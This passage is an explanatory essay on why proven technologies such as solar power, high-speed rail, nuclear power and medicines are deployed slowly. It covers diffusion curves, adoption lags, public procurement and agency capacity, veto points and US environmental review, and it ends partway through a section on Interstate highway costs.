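# Why proven technologies are deployed slowly: high-speed rail, nuclear power, medical approvals and the prospects for AI

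## What deployment is and how long it has taken

Deployment means putting a technology that already works into service at scale, including the building, buying and authorising this requires. It has usually been slow. Railways, electricity and solar power each took decades to go from a first working version to common use, and some countries got there a generation or more before others. Economists, engineers and political scientists have long disagreed about why countries differ. Artificial intelligence has revived the dispute, because rapid improvement in AI systems does not by itself put them to use in hospitals, firms and ministries.

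### The stages, with solar power as the example

Solar power is a useful example because its stages were so far apart. *Invention*, the first working version of a technology, came in 1954, when Bell Labs in the United States made a silicon photovoltaic cell. *Release*, when a product becomes available to users, came 29 years later, in 1983, according to an International Energy Agency timeline. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces that timeline. The release date is partly a matter of judgement, since satellites were carrying solar cells by 1958.

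*Adoption* is the decision of a person, firm or public body to use a technology, such as when a household orders solar panels or a utility signs for a solar farm. Deployment covers what has to happen before the power flows, such as permits, contracts, construction and a grid connection. *Diffusion* is the spread of use through a population or economy, which analysts measure by how many users there are and how much they use the technology. Germany and Spain took 25 years after market introduction to get 1% of their electricity from solar power (Dugoua and Noailly, *Diffusion of Clean Technologies*, 2026). Worldwide, solar supplied 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little under 9% of the 31,779 terawatt-hours demanded (Argus Media, *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise*, 2026, reporting the annual review by the energy think-tank Ember).

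A technology can also spread very soon after release, if spread is measured only by whether each country has any users. According to WIPO, generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though that is far short of general use.

### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land sown with hybrid seed over time. The share rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off near a ceiling, and this S-shaped curve became the standard picture of diffusion. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) sorts the explanations for the curve into two families. The first is based on differences among users. A large firm with skilled staff, for example, gains from a new tool before a small one does. The second is based on users' influence on each other. Each adopter spreads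 information that lowers the risk for the next, and adoption slows when few non-users remain.

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is the level of use in year t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling, and k is the steepness. While use is small, it grows at a rate of roughly k. For example, k = 0.15 a year means growth of about 16% a year. This percentage falls as use approaches the ceiling.

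Analysts compare technologies by how long they take to go from 10% to 90% of their final use. Use reaches 10% of L when the exponential term equals 9, and 90% when it equals 1/9. These points fall ln(9)/k years before and after t₀, so they are 2 ln(9)/k, or about 4.39/k, years apart. A k of 0.15 gives about 29 years. This measure leaves out the long, flat start. With the same k, the climb from 1% to 10% takes another 16 years, during which the technology looks marginal.

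The ceiling is the weak point, because nobody knows it in advance. By 2025 solar power had come 29% of the way to its ceiling if it settles at 30% of the world's electricity, but only 11% if it settles at 80%. Recent growth does not show where the ceiling is, because solar output rose by 30% in 2025, the fastest rate in eight years, whereas on a logistic curve the percentage growth rate would be falling.

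A deeper objection is that Griliches counted adopters without measuring how much they used the technology, so a country with one telephone per village counts the same as a country with one in every pocket. When Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, included intensity of use, the logistic shape disappeared. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, therefore separate arrival from intensity of use in their data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. The gap in intensity can be as large as the gap in arrival. Fink and colleagues estimate that once a technology has arrived, developing economies use it at about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. For cars, the figure is less than a quarter.

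### How long countries have waited

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the best-known study of when technologies reach different countries. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds an average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, of 45 years. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives a mean of 47 years and a median of 35, so some very late adoptions raise the average.

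They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the curve of its later use, rather than looking up the first ship or telephone. Use climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and flattens later, and they took the American curve as the template. The first American steamship patent dates from 1788, and the method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates come from a model, which gave no usable estimate for about a third of the pairs of country and technology.

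Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology that appeared ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster. This acceleration was nearly the same before and after 1950, so computers and post-war trade cannot have started it.

Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in how long countries wait to adopt them, and differences between countries account for 18%. The two jointly account for another 11%, and the model does not explain the rest. Geography and culture do not fix how long a country waits. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often waited longer than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies from before 1950, but adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did.

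Fink and colleagues updated the exercise with 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 for spinning machinery to 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. The short lags for recent technologies need some care, because a technology from 2009 cannot show a forty-year lag in data that end in 2023. The 4G figure is also based on how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Newer technologies do not always have shorter lags. Solar power has a lag of 56 years, compared with 49 for electricity, which is seventy years older.

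### Why some technologies spread faster

Deployment times vary widely even within the energy sector. The International Energy Agency's timeline, as WIPO reproduces it, separately shows the time from prototype to market and the time from market to a 1% share in the first country to reach it.

| Technology (first country to reach 1%) | Prototype to market, years | Market to 1%, years |
|---|---|---|
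| LED lighting (United Kingdom) | 10 | 10 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 18 | 6 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 21 | 10 |
| Electric cars with lithium-ion batteries (Norway) | 29 | 6 |
| Solar power (Germany) | 29 | 25 |
| Direct reduced iron (United States) | 62 | 8 |

Nuclear power took less than half as long as solar to reach its first 1%, even though solar later fared better. Dugoua and Noailly stress that factories turn out solar panels by the million as standard units, whereas each large reactor is a custom project with a long lead time. Solar's advantage appeared only once mass production had begun. Module costs fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

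The broadest comparison so far supports their point about design. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, assembled 5,990 national records for 130 technologies and kept the 1,750 that fitted a logistic curve well. The median k was 0.16, or 27.5 years from 10% to 90%. Small, cheap and simple technologies spread faster than large and complex ones. The median k was 0.19 (23 years) for standardised products and 0.11 (40 years) for products that need tailoring to each customer or site. The sample includes only technologies that succeeded well enough to leave a record, so diffusion must be slower when failures are included.

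### What "proven" leaves open

Engineers grade a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s and the International Energy Agency later extended to eleven levels. Levels 7 and 8 are pilots and demonstrations at scale. Level 9 is the first commercial use. At level 10 the technology is commercially competitive but still has integration problems to solve, and at level 11 it is widely used. Dugoua and Noailly list ordinary silicon solar panels at level 10, seventy years after the first cell.

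People tend to call a technology proven at around level 8 or 9, when it works outside the laboratory. At that point its cost may still be unknown, or known to be prohibitive, as with the solar cell of 1954. Its safety in use may also be unknown, because a trial with three thousand patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in fifty thousand. The technology may also not suit local conditions. Breeders have to adapt genetically modified crops to local soil, climate and pests, and WIPO puts the average time from discovery to regulatory approval at 16.5 years. Even then, the speed of adoption differs between countries. Genetically modified cotton reached 80% of cotton land in about ten years in the United States and in five in South Africa, and WIPO attributes South Africa's faster adoption partly to simpler approval.

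So a delay after a technology has been proven may be waste, or it may be the time in which people find out what the technology costs and whom it hurts. The main difficulty in the three cases that follow is telling these apart.

**Medical approvals.** A new medicine, vaccine or device first "works" when controlled trials show a benefit, and a regulator must then approve it before doctors can prescribe it widely. The modern form of these trials dates from a British test of streptomycin against tuberculosis in the late 1940s. In the 1960s and 1970s, many drugs reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States. Since the 1990s, the American regulator has more often been the first to approve.

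**High-speed rail.** High-speed trains run at well over 200 kilometres an hour, mostly on new track built for them. Japan opened the first line in 1964. France and Spain followed with national networks. China began building on a large scale only in the 2000s and has since built more than the rest of the world together. Britain and the United States have built very little.

**Nuclear power.** A reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to drive turbines. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago in 1942, and reactors were supplying electricity to Soviet and British grids by the mid-1950s. France moved most of its electricity supply to nuclear power in roughly fifteen years from the mid-1970s. The United States built the world's largest fleet of reactors, then almost stopped ordering new ones.

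### Four explanations

Three terms recur in arguments about these cases. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *Procurement* is the rules and practices by which public bodies choose, contract with and pay suppliers. A *veto point* is a stage at which some party can stop or delay a project.

The statistics offer only limited support for blaming slow deployment on the state. In the records that Greene and colleagues collected, a country's score for state capacity explained only 2% of the differences in speed, and no combination of factors explained more than 32%. But they measured how quickly adoption rose once it had begun, which leaves out the years a country waited before then. Their data also combine household appliances, which families can just buy, with power stations, which need a licence. When they held the size of the technology and the type of government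 constant, higher state capacity was associated with faster diffusion.

The first explanation is that public bodies cannot build or buy well because they lack the staff and skill to specify a project and manage its contractors. If so, a country should deploy technologies much more slowly where the state is the customer than where it is not. The second is that there are too many veto points, so neighbours, courts and local governments can hold up even a competent agency. The third is that regulators take the blame for harm from what they approve, but hardly any for harm from what they delay. The fourth is that technologies are deployed slowly mainly because they are expensive, hard to build or useless without other investments, rather than because of institutions. On this view, a government that removed every procedural obstacle would still have to wait for costs to fall.

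## The view that governments lack the staff and skill to build and buy

Governments rarely build infrastructure themselves. They decide what they want, hire private firms to build it and check the work. According to the first explanation, deployment goes wrong at these steps because agencies have too few capable engineers and buyers. Such agencies order the wrong thing, attract few bidders and cannot tell when a contractor is overcharging. This would explain why countries with the same tunnelling machines and comparable wealth pay very different prices for a kilometre of metro.

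*State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* (Liscow 2024) gives the fullest recent account of the problem in the United States. State capacity differs from both the size of a government and its legal powers. US federal spending more than quadrupled in real terms between 1960 and 2019, while the number of civilian employees in the executive branch hardly changed. A highway department may have the legal right to take land, close roads and reject bad work, but no engineer who knows when to do so.

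Some people object in principle to a more capable state because its officials may override local wishes or lack the information that market prices provide. Liscow accepts the risk but replies that most roads are free to use, so prices provide little information about where to build a new one, and someone in government has to work it out.

### Measuring capacity

One measure of government capacity is the number of staff relative to spending. Between 1997 and 2022, the number of civil engineers in American government barely changed, while public spending on infrastructure construction rose from $597 billion to $857 billion in constant dollars. Spending per engineer therefore rose by about 44%. The number of civil engineers at private firms more than doubled over the same period, which suggests that governments were contracting out more of the work.

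Pay is a second measure. In the early 1960s, federal employees earned about as much as private employees in comparable jobs. By the mid-2010s, a gap of 35% had opened in favor of private employees, and in 2022 it was still 24%. These figures leave out pensions and other benefits, and the method of comparison changed several times.

The third measure is results. Building urban transit in the United States costs about $560 million per kilometre, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is $218 million, and Spain, Portugal and South Korea build for about a sixth of the American figure. These figures understate the gap, because the United States puts relatively little of its track in tunnels, which are more expensive to build.

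However, the size of the gap depends on the sample. The Eno Center for Transportation, an American research group, compared 180 projects in the United States, Canada and Western Europe, and found that both tunnelled and surface lines cost nearly 50% more per mile in the United States. Including New York City raises the premium for tunnelled lines to about 250%. Results are also the least specific of the three measures, since wages, geology and politics affect costs too, so a high price alone does not show that an agency is incompetent.

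### Personnel and tools

Liscow divides the American problem into personnel, procedures and tools. Among procedures, he is most concerned with environmental review and the lawsuits that follow it, which are also central to the second explanation.

The personnel problem is clearest in the states, which build most highways. Their highway departments lost about 40,000 employees, a fifth of the total, between 1997 and 2020, while total state employment grew. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) reports that heads of state transport departments blame retirements, competition from private firms and low pay. Slow hiring worsens staff shortages. At the transit authority in Cleveland, Ohio, filling a post recently took 86 steps and five months on average, and applicants gave up.

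Cutting these staff saves little, because they account for a small share of a project's cost. In 1975, planning, research and administration made up less than 3% of the cost of the interstate highways. But the same few people choose the route, write the contract and approve the payments, so their mistakes affect the rest of the spending.

The problem extends beyond construction to software. When the federal health insurance website HealthCare.gov failed at its launch in 2013, the agency in charge had three contractors for every employee. Government auditors later found that the agency had tried to direct these contractors before it knew key technical requirements.

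Liscow uses "tools" to mean data systems and the ability to plan years ahead. American data on infrastructure costs are very poor. Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025) had to request records from individual states for *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* to find out what it costs to resurface a mile of road. Weather and road roughness explained 39% of the differences in cost between states in the data they collected, but only 11% in the federal government's data, which suggests that the federal data are mostly noise.

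A buyer needs reliable prices to recognise a bad offer. Turkey, Italy and Spain publish official unit prices for construction work, according to the Transit Costs Project (2023), a research group at New York University. New York's transit agency commissions detailed cost estimates but treats most of them as trade secrets.

### How a public works purchase goes wrong

*Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) sets out the steps American states follow to buy road resurfacing. First, the agency decides on the scope of the work, and its own engineer or a consultant draws the plans and estimates the cost. Contractors who receive vague plans raise their bids to cover the risk, or expect to charge for changes later. Officials and contractors surveyed for the paper most often attributed cost overruns to changes in a project's scope.

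The agency then advertises the job with a list of quantities, such as gallons of sealant and tons of asphalt. Often few firms respond. Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, reports an average of 3.3 bidders, with two or fewer on a third of projects. Each additional bidder is associated with costs about 8% lower. Paperwork may deter firms from bidding. The states' basic contract documents range from 45 to 382 pages, and an extra 50 pages is associated with costs 10% higher.

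Each firm quotes a price for every item on the list. The agency multiplies the prices by the quantities, and the lowest total normally wins. This is reasonable for resurfacing a road, where one firm's asphalt is much like another's, but riskier for building a metro tunnel. Italian agencies give technical quality 70–80% of the weight when they choose a metro contractor, and French agencies give it 60%. California has used 30%, which the Transit Costs Project considers too little to separate good bids from bad. Istanbul does choose the lowest bid, but it has many competing contractors, enforces strict standards and limits overruns to 20% of the contract.

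Once work starts, the agency and the contractor amend the contract through *change orders*. One California contractor received $12,000 after striking unexpected rock, and another received $404,250 to redo work when a specified material performed badly. Firms no longer compete at this stage, because the agency is dealing with a single contractor whose machines are already on the site. Niehaus (2025) argues in *From Vetocracy to Capacity* that American procurement rewards firms for bidding artificially low and recovering the money through change orders and litigation.

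The lowest bid can become the most expensive contract. Suppose an agency's plans list 10,000 tonnes of asphalt and 1,000 cubic metres of rock to remove, but nobody has surveyed the ground properly and there are really 6,000 cubic metres of rock.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, per tonne | $100 | $80 |
| Rock, per cubic metre | $100 | $250 |
| Bid, on the listed quantities | $1,100,000 | $1,050,000 |
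| Final bill, on the true quantities | $1,600,000 | $2,300,000 |

Firm B wins by $50,000 but costs $700,000 more than Firm A would have. It could have done this without breaking any rule, by knowing the area and guessing that the plans understated the rock. A proper survey would have given Firm A the contract, and an engineer with a list of normal prices would have questioned $250 for rock.

A single fixed price for the whole job would not solve the problem, because the two sides would have no agreed price for the additional rock. In work on Indian coal plants that the Transit Costs Project cites, Ryan (2020) found that fixed-price contracts encouraged firms to bid low and then get more money by renegotiating.

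If the agency and the contractor cannot agree on a change, the project may stop while the contractor charges for idle machines, and the dispute may end in court. Spanish agencies largely avoid this because their own engineers supervise the contractor and approve changes, and the contract already includes a price for each item.

An agency without its own engineers has to hire outsiders to check the work of other outsiders. Boston's transit agency had only four to six full-time employees managing an extension of its Green Line, the largest project in its history. Consultants ran each stage and spent time on plainly unworkable options, such as a tunnel beneath a corridor the railway already had, and nobody at the agency was in a position to stop them. This version of the project failed because its costs had grown so much, and the agency then hired a manager and built its own team. On California's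 high-speed railway, some state employees reportedly answered to the consultants.

### Do better buyers pay less?

Liscow and colleagues tested the argument on American highways. They surveyed 123 officials in all 50 states and 211 contractors in 47 about how their state would handle the same five-mile resurfacing job, then compared the answers with the cost of about five similar projects in each state. They chose resurfacing partly because it seldom provokes organised opposition or lawsuits, so these are unlikely to explain high costs in the sample.

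Most of the officials (88%) and contractors (59%) said the officials' departments had too few staff. Most also said consultants raised costs (64% of officials and 78% of contractors). But the officials had an interest in larger budgets, and the contractors were partly describing their rivals and customers.

The cost data support them only weakly. One more highway employee per thousand residents is associated with costs about 26% lower, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be zero. The researchers also compared costs with 79 survey answers, and few of the correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many at once. Those that did concerned topics such as change orders and efforts to find more bidders.

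Their evidence from California is stronger, because it compares engineers who work for the same agency under the same laws. They linked about 1,700 highway projects to the engineers in charge. Job title and year explain over 80% of the differences in these engineers' pay, and the researchers treated the remaining differences as a rough measure of quality. Projects cost 14% less when the engineer in charge of the whole project was at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th, a saving of $384,000 on the median project. Better engineers who supervised only the construction reduced overruns by about 11% but total costs by less than 1%, because they came too late to affect the plans or the bidding.

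The true benefit may be greater than 14%, because managers tend to give experienced engineers the larger and more complex jobs. Pew Charitable Trusts presents the figure as the saving from using state engineers instead of consultants, but the study compared stronger state engineers with weaker ones.

The same researchers found that if an additional 1% of a district's engineers retired in a given year, projects awarded that year cost 4.3% more on average and took nearly 12 days longer. Across California, this would add about $80 million in project costs, compared with $14 million saved in pay and benefits. Engineers might retire to escape difficult projects, which would produce the same pattern, but many leave soon after they qualify for a pension at 50. A more serious reservation is that a few expensive projects may account for much of the average increase, since the effect on the median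 project was only about half as large and not statistically significant.

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied federal purchases of services and public works from 2010 to 2015. It measured the competence of 96 bureaus by how employees rated the quality of their own unit's work. A simple comparison of agencies is misleading. The Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs had the lowest ratings, but NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the highest, had worse delays and overruns, probably because NASA buys more complicated things.

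To get round this, they used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff, which disrupt a bureau for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. They estimated that an increase in competence of one standard deviation, a typical difference between bureaus, reduced delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by half. These estimates are about ten times as large as those from the simple comparison, so they depend heavily on the assumption that the deaths affected contracts only through the bureau's general competence. The researchers also found signs that cooperation within an office mattered more than individual skill. If so, training individual buyers may achieve less than reorganising the office.

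Who does the buying affects the price even of simple goods that need no design work. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examined 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. The officials and organisations doing the buying accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for narrowly defined items. A preference for domestic suppliers improved results only when the officials doing the buying were ineffective.

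### Why New York pays so much

The Transit Costs Project has collected costs for more than 900 transit projects in 59 countries. It studied New York and Boston in detail, along with three places that build cheaply: Sweden, Istanbul and Italian cities. The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line in the cheaper places. The project broke this difference into five factors, which multiply because each one raises costs that the others have already raised.

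| Source of extra cost | Multiplier | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Station size and digging method | 2.06 | Excavations about twice the length of the platforms or more |
| Systems and fittings | 1.35 | A different design for each station, down to the escalators |
| Labour | 1.5 | More workers and supervisors for the same task |
| Procurement | 1.85 | Red tape, weak competition and charges for bearing risk |
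| Design and management | 1.2 | 21% of construction costs, compared with 5–10% elsewhere |

The factors in the last two rows result most directly from poor buying, and together they multiply the cost by about 2.2. An agency that bought as well as Milan's, but built the same stations with the same crews, would still have paid about four times the normal price. A more capable agency would probably have built smaller stations too. The department that runs the trains asked for some of the excess space, and nobody overruled the request.

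The procurement figure is also the least certain of the five, because it relies heavily on interviews. Contractors put the cost of red tape and poor oversight at 15–20%, while one experienced manager thought that procurement problems as a whole doubled costs.

The comparison is more convincing as evidence that high costs are avoidable. Istanbul lies in an earthquake zone, with a high water table and buried antiquities, and its government went through several financial and political crises. It still built metro lines for an average of $236 million per mile, 72% below the American average, with 80% of their length in tunnels, according to Streetsblog NYC's *How Istanbul Builds Subways Cheap and What U.S. Cities Can Learn* (2025). Turkish construction workers earn little, but Sweden also builds cheaply with well-paid tunnellers, so low wages cannot be the general explanation for low costs.

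### The case for consultants

Agencies have sensible reasons to hire outsiders. A city that builds one metro line in thirty years does not need a permanent team of tunnel designers. Consultants can start quickly and leave when the work ends, the agency owes them no pension, and their firms can pay salaries that the state cannot match. Consultants bring experience from other cities and can be neutral in disputes between an agency's departments. Outsourcing may look worse than it is because agencies are more likely to use it for unfamiliar and difficult projects.

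Most people who favour in-house staff would still use consultants, but they argue that a consultant needs a client who knows what to ask for. Consultants who bill for their time have an incentive to plan larger projects, and one state official complained that they design everything for "100% confidence of no failure". French cities also use consultants, but they employ enough engineers to direct them, and spend only 5–10% of construction costs on design and management.

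A city that rarely builds can also borrow public expertise. Milan's municipal engineering company, which has worked on the city's metro since 1955, designs lines for Naples, Genoa and other Italian cities. The Transit Costs Project suggests that an American federal agency could do the same.

Another argument for outsourcing is that private firms can take on the risk of overruns. But they charge for this in their bids, and the protection can fail. Maryland's partnership for its Purple Line was supposed to transfer the risks of design, inflation and moving utilities to a private company. When costs rose sharply, the company left the project with a $250 million termination payment. Much of the risk had stayed with the state, because it could hardly abandon a half-built railway.

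### Cause or symptom?

Agencies may be weak because politicians fund construction in bursts. An agency then has no reason to keep experts through the quiet years, and is short of them when the money returns. When Boston began planning the Green Line project, it had not extended its network since the 1980s. Milan and Istanbul built continuously, which kept their engineers and contractors in practice. If so, hiring more engineers without a steady programme of work would achieve little, because they would soon have no work or leave.

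Political interference can also raise costs and weaken agencies. American politicians often present transit projects as a source of jobs, which makes higher spending look like a benefit. They also tend to commit to a project before anyone has designed it properly. In 2016, Seattle's voters approved a set of transit lines whose design was 1–2% complete, and these are now late and over budget. Even a competent agency would struggle to save money after such a promise, because cutting anything would break the promise.

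The best evidence that capacity matters in its own right comes from California. The comparison of retirements controlled for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected the whole state in a given year, including most changes in politics and funding. Losing engineers was still associated with higher costs. Stockholm built two rail tunnels at low to medium cost after a gap of a generation, which is some evidence against the idea that only continuous building keeps costs down, though it had to rely on large international firms.

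But the measured effects of staffing and skill are much smaller than the cost gap they are supposed to explain. Replacing a mediocre Californian engineer with a good one saves 14%, while American transit costs about two and a half times the OECD average. Costs also rose well before the fall in state highway staff that Liscow documents, which starts in 1997. The real cost of a mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Public pay was already falling behind in that period, so a loss of skill may have contributed, but New York's subways had become unusually expensive as early as the 1930s.

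Projects that the state does not buy are also slow, which suggests that poor public purchasing is not the main obstacle. Private companies design, finance and own most American energy infrastructure. Liscow cites International Energy Agency figures showing that a very high-voltage power line typically takes five to 13 years. The companies can hire whichever engineers they like, but they still need permits.

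## The view that too many parties can delay or block a project

The second explanation is that democracies have added too many veto points of all kinds since the 1960s, not just permits. Most of its advocates write about the United States.

### From adversarial legalism to *Abundance*

The political scientist Robert Kagan called the American pattern *adversarial legalism*. Anyone a policy affects can start a lawsuit, the parties can dispute both the rules and how they are applied, and no official's decision is final. Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, in an essay for the Niskanen Center, an American think-tank, retell his best-known case, the dredging of Oakland's harbour in California.

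The port began planning in the 1970s to deepen the harbour for larger ships, and Congress authorised the work in 1986, but there was a dispute over where to dump the mud. After objections to a site in San Francisco Bay, the port proposed one along the coast, and an environmental group sued to have the mud taken 50 miles out to sea. The port settled with environmental and fishing groups on a site 10 miles out, but another fishing group sued over the settlement. A federal court rejected that suit, and then a different group stopped the project in a state court with a different legal argument. When the port tried to use a river delta instead, a water agency sued. The port finished in 1995, after nine years of litigation and delay, and dumped some of the mud in the Bay, as it had first proposed. No court or agency established that any of the plans was dangerous.

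Kagan argued that the delay occurred because no one had the authority to settle the matter. In much of Western Europe, national associations of employers and workers negotiate with the government, and parliament ratifies the result. In the United States, a settlement does not bind groups that refuse to sign it.

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, focuses on the procedures that agencies must follow before they act. Lawyers usually defend these as a source of legitimacy and a protection against special interests. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) argues that both benefits are exaggerated. He points out that Republicans in Congress have proposed additional procedures, such as oral hearings with cross-examination, because they want less regulation. If more procedure weakens regulators, he argues, people who want active government should ask for less procedure. Agencies would still answer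 to Congress and the president.

Francis Fukuyama applied this argument to whole political systems in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014). He called the United States a "vetocracy", in which the separation of powers, party polarisation and organised interests let many groups block decisions that few have the power to make. In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, by contrast, a government with a majority can usually pass what it wants. Britain has nevertheless built very little high-speed rail, so a constitution with few vetoes does not guarantee fast construction.

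Two books from 2025 brought the argument to a wider public. In *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that laws that reformers designed in the 1970s to stop destructive building now obstruct the housing, railways and clean energy that many of the same reformers want. They also criticise governments for attaching too many other goals to each project. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* traces the problem to a shift among American progressives, who once wanted to concentrate power in public bodies that could get things done but, after the abuses of mid-century planners, came to think it more important to protect citizens from them.

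These writers disagree more about how hard the problem would be to fix than about what causes it. Burke and Barnes warn that Americans rely on lawsuits because they distrust officials and experts, so a reform that removes lawsuits must also give someone else authority that the public will accept.

### The arithmetic of many consents

Suppose a project needs 30 consents, each has a 95% chance of arriving on time, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 30 arrive on time is

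0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The project therefore has a 79% chance of some delay, although each consent looks reliable on its own. With 15 consents, the chance of no delay would be 46%. For a project with all 30 to have a 50% chance of no delay, each consent would need a 97.7% chance of arriving on time.

In practice, the outcomes are seldom independent. If politics is favourable four times out of five, each consent might be 99% likely to be on time in favourable periods and 79% likely in unfavourable ones. Each consent's average chance of being on time is still 95%, but the chance of no delay rises from 21% to 59%, because the late consents are concentrated in the unfavourable periods. If all 30 consents depended on the same event, the chance of no delay would be 95%. The correlation can also be negative, which can push that chance below 21%. In Oakland, for example, moving the mud away from one group's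 waters took it towards another's, so satisfying one objector created another.

Correlation does not change the average number of late consents, which is 1.5 in all these examples. If each late consent adds a year and the consents run one after another, the expected delay is 18 months with or without correlation. If they run at the same time and are independent, it is about nine months. A government could also cut the delay to nine months by abolishing half the consents and keeping the rest in sequence.

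A veto does less damage if its holder can sell it. If a railway is worth $100 million more than it costs, its builder can easily compensate a neighbour for $5 million of harm from noise, and both sides gain. This becomes harder as the number of vetoes grows, because each holder can demand a share of the project's value rather than compensation for harm. If 30 holders each ask for $5 million, the total is $150 million and the railway is no longer worth building, even if their combined harm is only $10 million. Paying veto holders also requires an agreement that lasts, which the port of Oakland could not get.

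Designers may instead change the project to protect it from objectors. Foarta and Ting (2022), in *Organizational Capacity and Project Dynamics*, model a project that its opponents may come to control before it is finished. The agency moves the project forward in each period with probability p, which represents its capacity. Opponents in control can halt it for a period and try to redirect its benefits to themselves, and they succeed with probability q. The results depend on how p compares with q when the designer is likely to lose control:

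- If p is at least twice q, the designer builds a large project and gives the opponents nothing.
- If p is between q and twice q, the designer makes the project wastefully large, so that delay would be expensive for everyone, and gives the opponents some of the benefits.
- If p is below q, long delays make a large project too expensive, so the designer keeps it small and shares the benefits more equally.

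In this model, hiring better staff for a weak agency can make its projects worse if objectors keep all their powers, because the agency moves from the third case to the second. The history of some large American projects is consistent with the model but is not a statistical test of it.

### Environmental review, step by step

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, became law in the United States in January 1970. It applies to projects that a federal agency builds, funds or approves, including many private ones. The agency has to study the environmental effects before it decides, but it may still choose a harmful option. A full review goes through these steps:

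1. The agency decides how much study the project needs. Routine actions fall under a *categorical exclusion* and need little or none. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter *environmental assessment*. If they are likely to be significant, it must prepare an *environmental impact statement*.
2. For an impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and begins *scoping*, in which it asks other agencies and the public which effects and alternatives to study.
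3. Its staff or consultants carry out the studies, compare the alternatives and write a draft. Other laws, such as those on endangered species and wetlands, may require separate consultations and permits.
4. Traditionally, the agency publishes the draft for comment, then answers the comments in a final statement.
5. The agency announces its choice in a *record of decision*.
6. Opponents can ask a federal court to find the review inadequate. They have 150 days for highway projects and up to six years for many others. If they win, the judge can send the review back to the agency, and may also cancel the approval or stop the work.

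The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years from notice of intent to decision. The median was 3.5 years, and a quarter took more than six. For statements finished in 2024, the Council reports a median of a little over two years, but this counts only the time to the final statement. Lawsuits can add further delay. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied cases that reached the appeal courts between 2013 and 2022 and found that the litigation ended an average of 4.2 years after the review did. The agencies won about 80% of these cases, so opponents often obtained a long delay without proving that the review was defective.

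Congress and the White House have since changed much of this system. In June 2023, Congress set deadlines of two years for impact statements and one year for assessments, and limited most statements to 150 pages. In February 2025, the Council withdrew the regulations that had governed federal reviews since 1978, and it made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and several no longer have to publish a draft for comment. In July 2025, Congress let developers pay 125% of the expected cost of a review to get an impact statement within a year. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would give opponents only 150 days to sue over any project.

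In May 2025, the Supreme Court limited how courts review environmental studies under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, environmental groups and a Colorado county had challenged the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court agreed with them that the federal railway regulator should have studied the effects of the additional oil drilling and refining that the line would make possible. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to ELR's case summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), it held that judges owe agencies substantial deference under NEPA and that the regulator did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time and place. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that,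 under the ruling, a court that finds a flaw in a review does not always have to suspend the approval while the agency corrects it.

How much this ruling speeds up construction depends on the lower courts. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, notes that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger and blames certain lower courts for turning a procedural duty into a weapon against large projects. Opponents can also still sue under other federal and state laws. Agencies will save time only if they trust the ruling enough to write shorter reviews.

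### What happened to the cost of Interstate highways

If citizens' new powers made building more expensive, costs should have risen after about 1970. In *Infrastructure Costs*, Brooks and Liscow (2021) tested this on the Interstate highways. They digitised each state's annual spending on new construction and matched it with the miles opened between 1958 and 1993. The Interstates suit this test because federal standards made a mile built in 1985 roughly the same product as a mile built in 1960.

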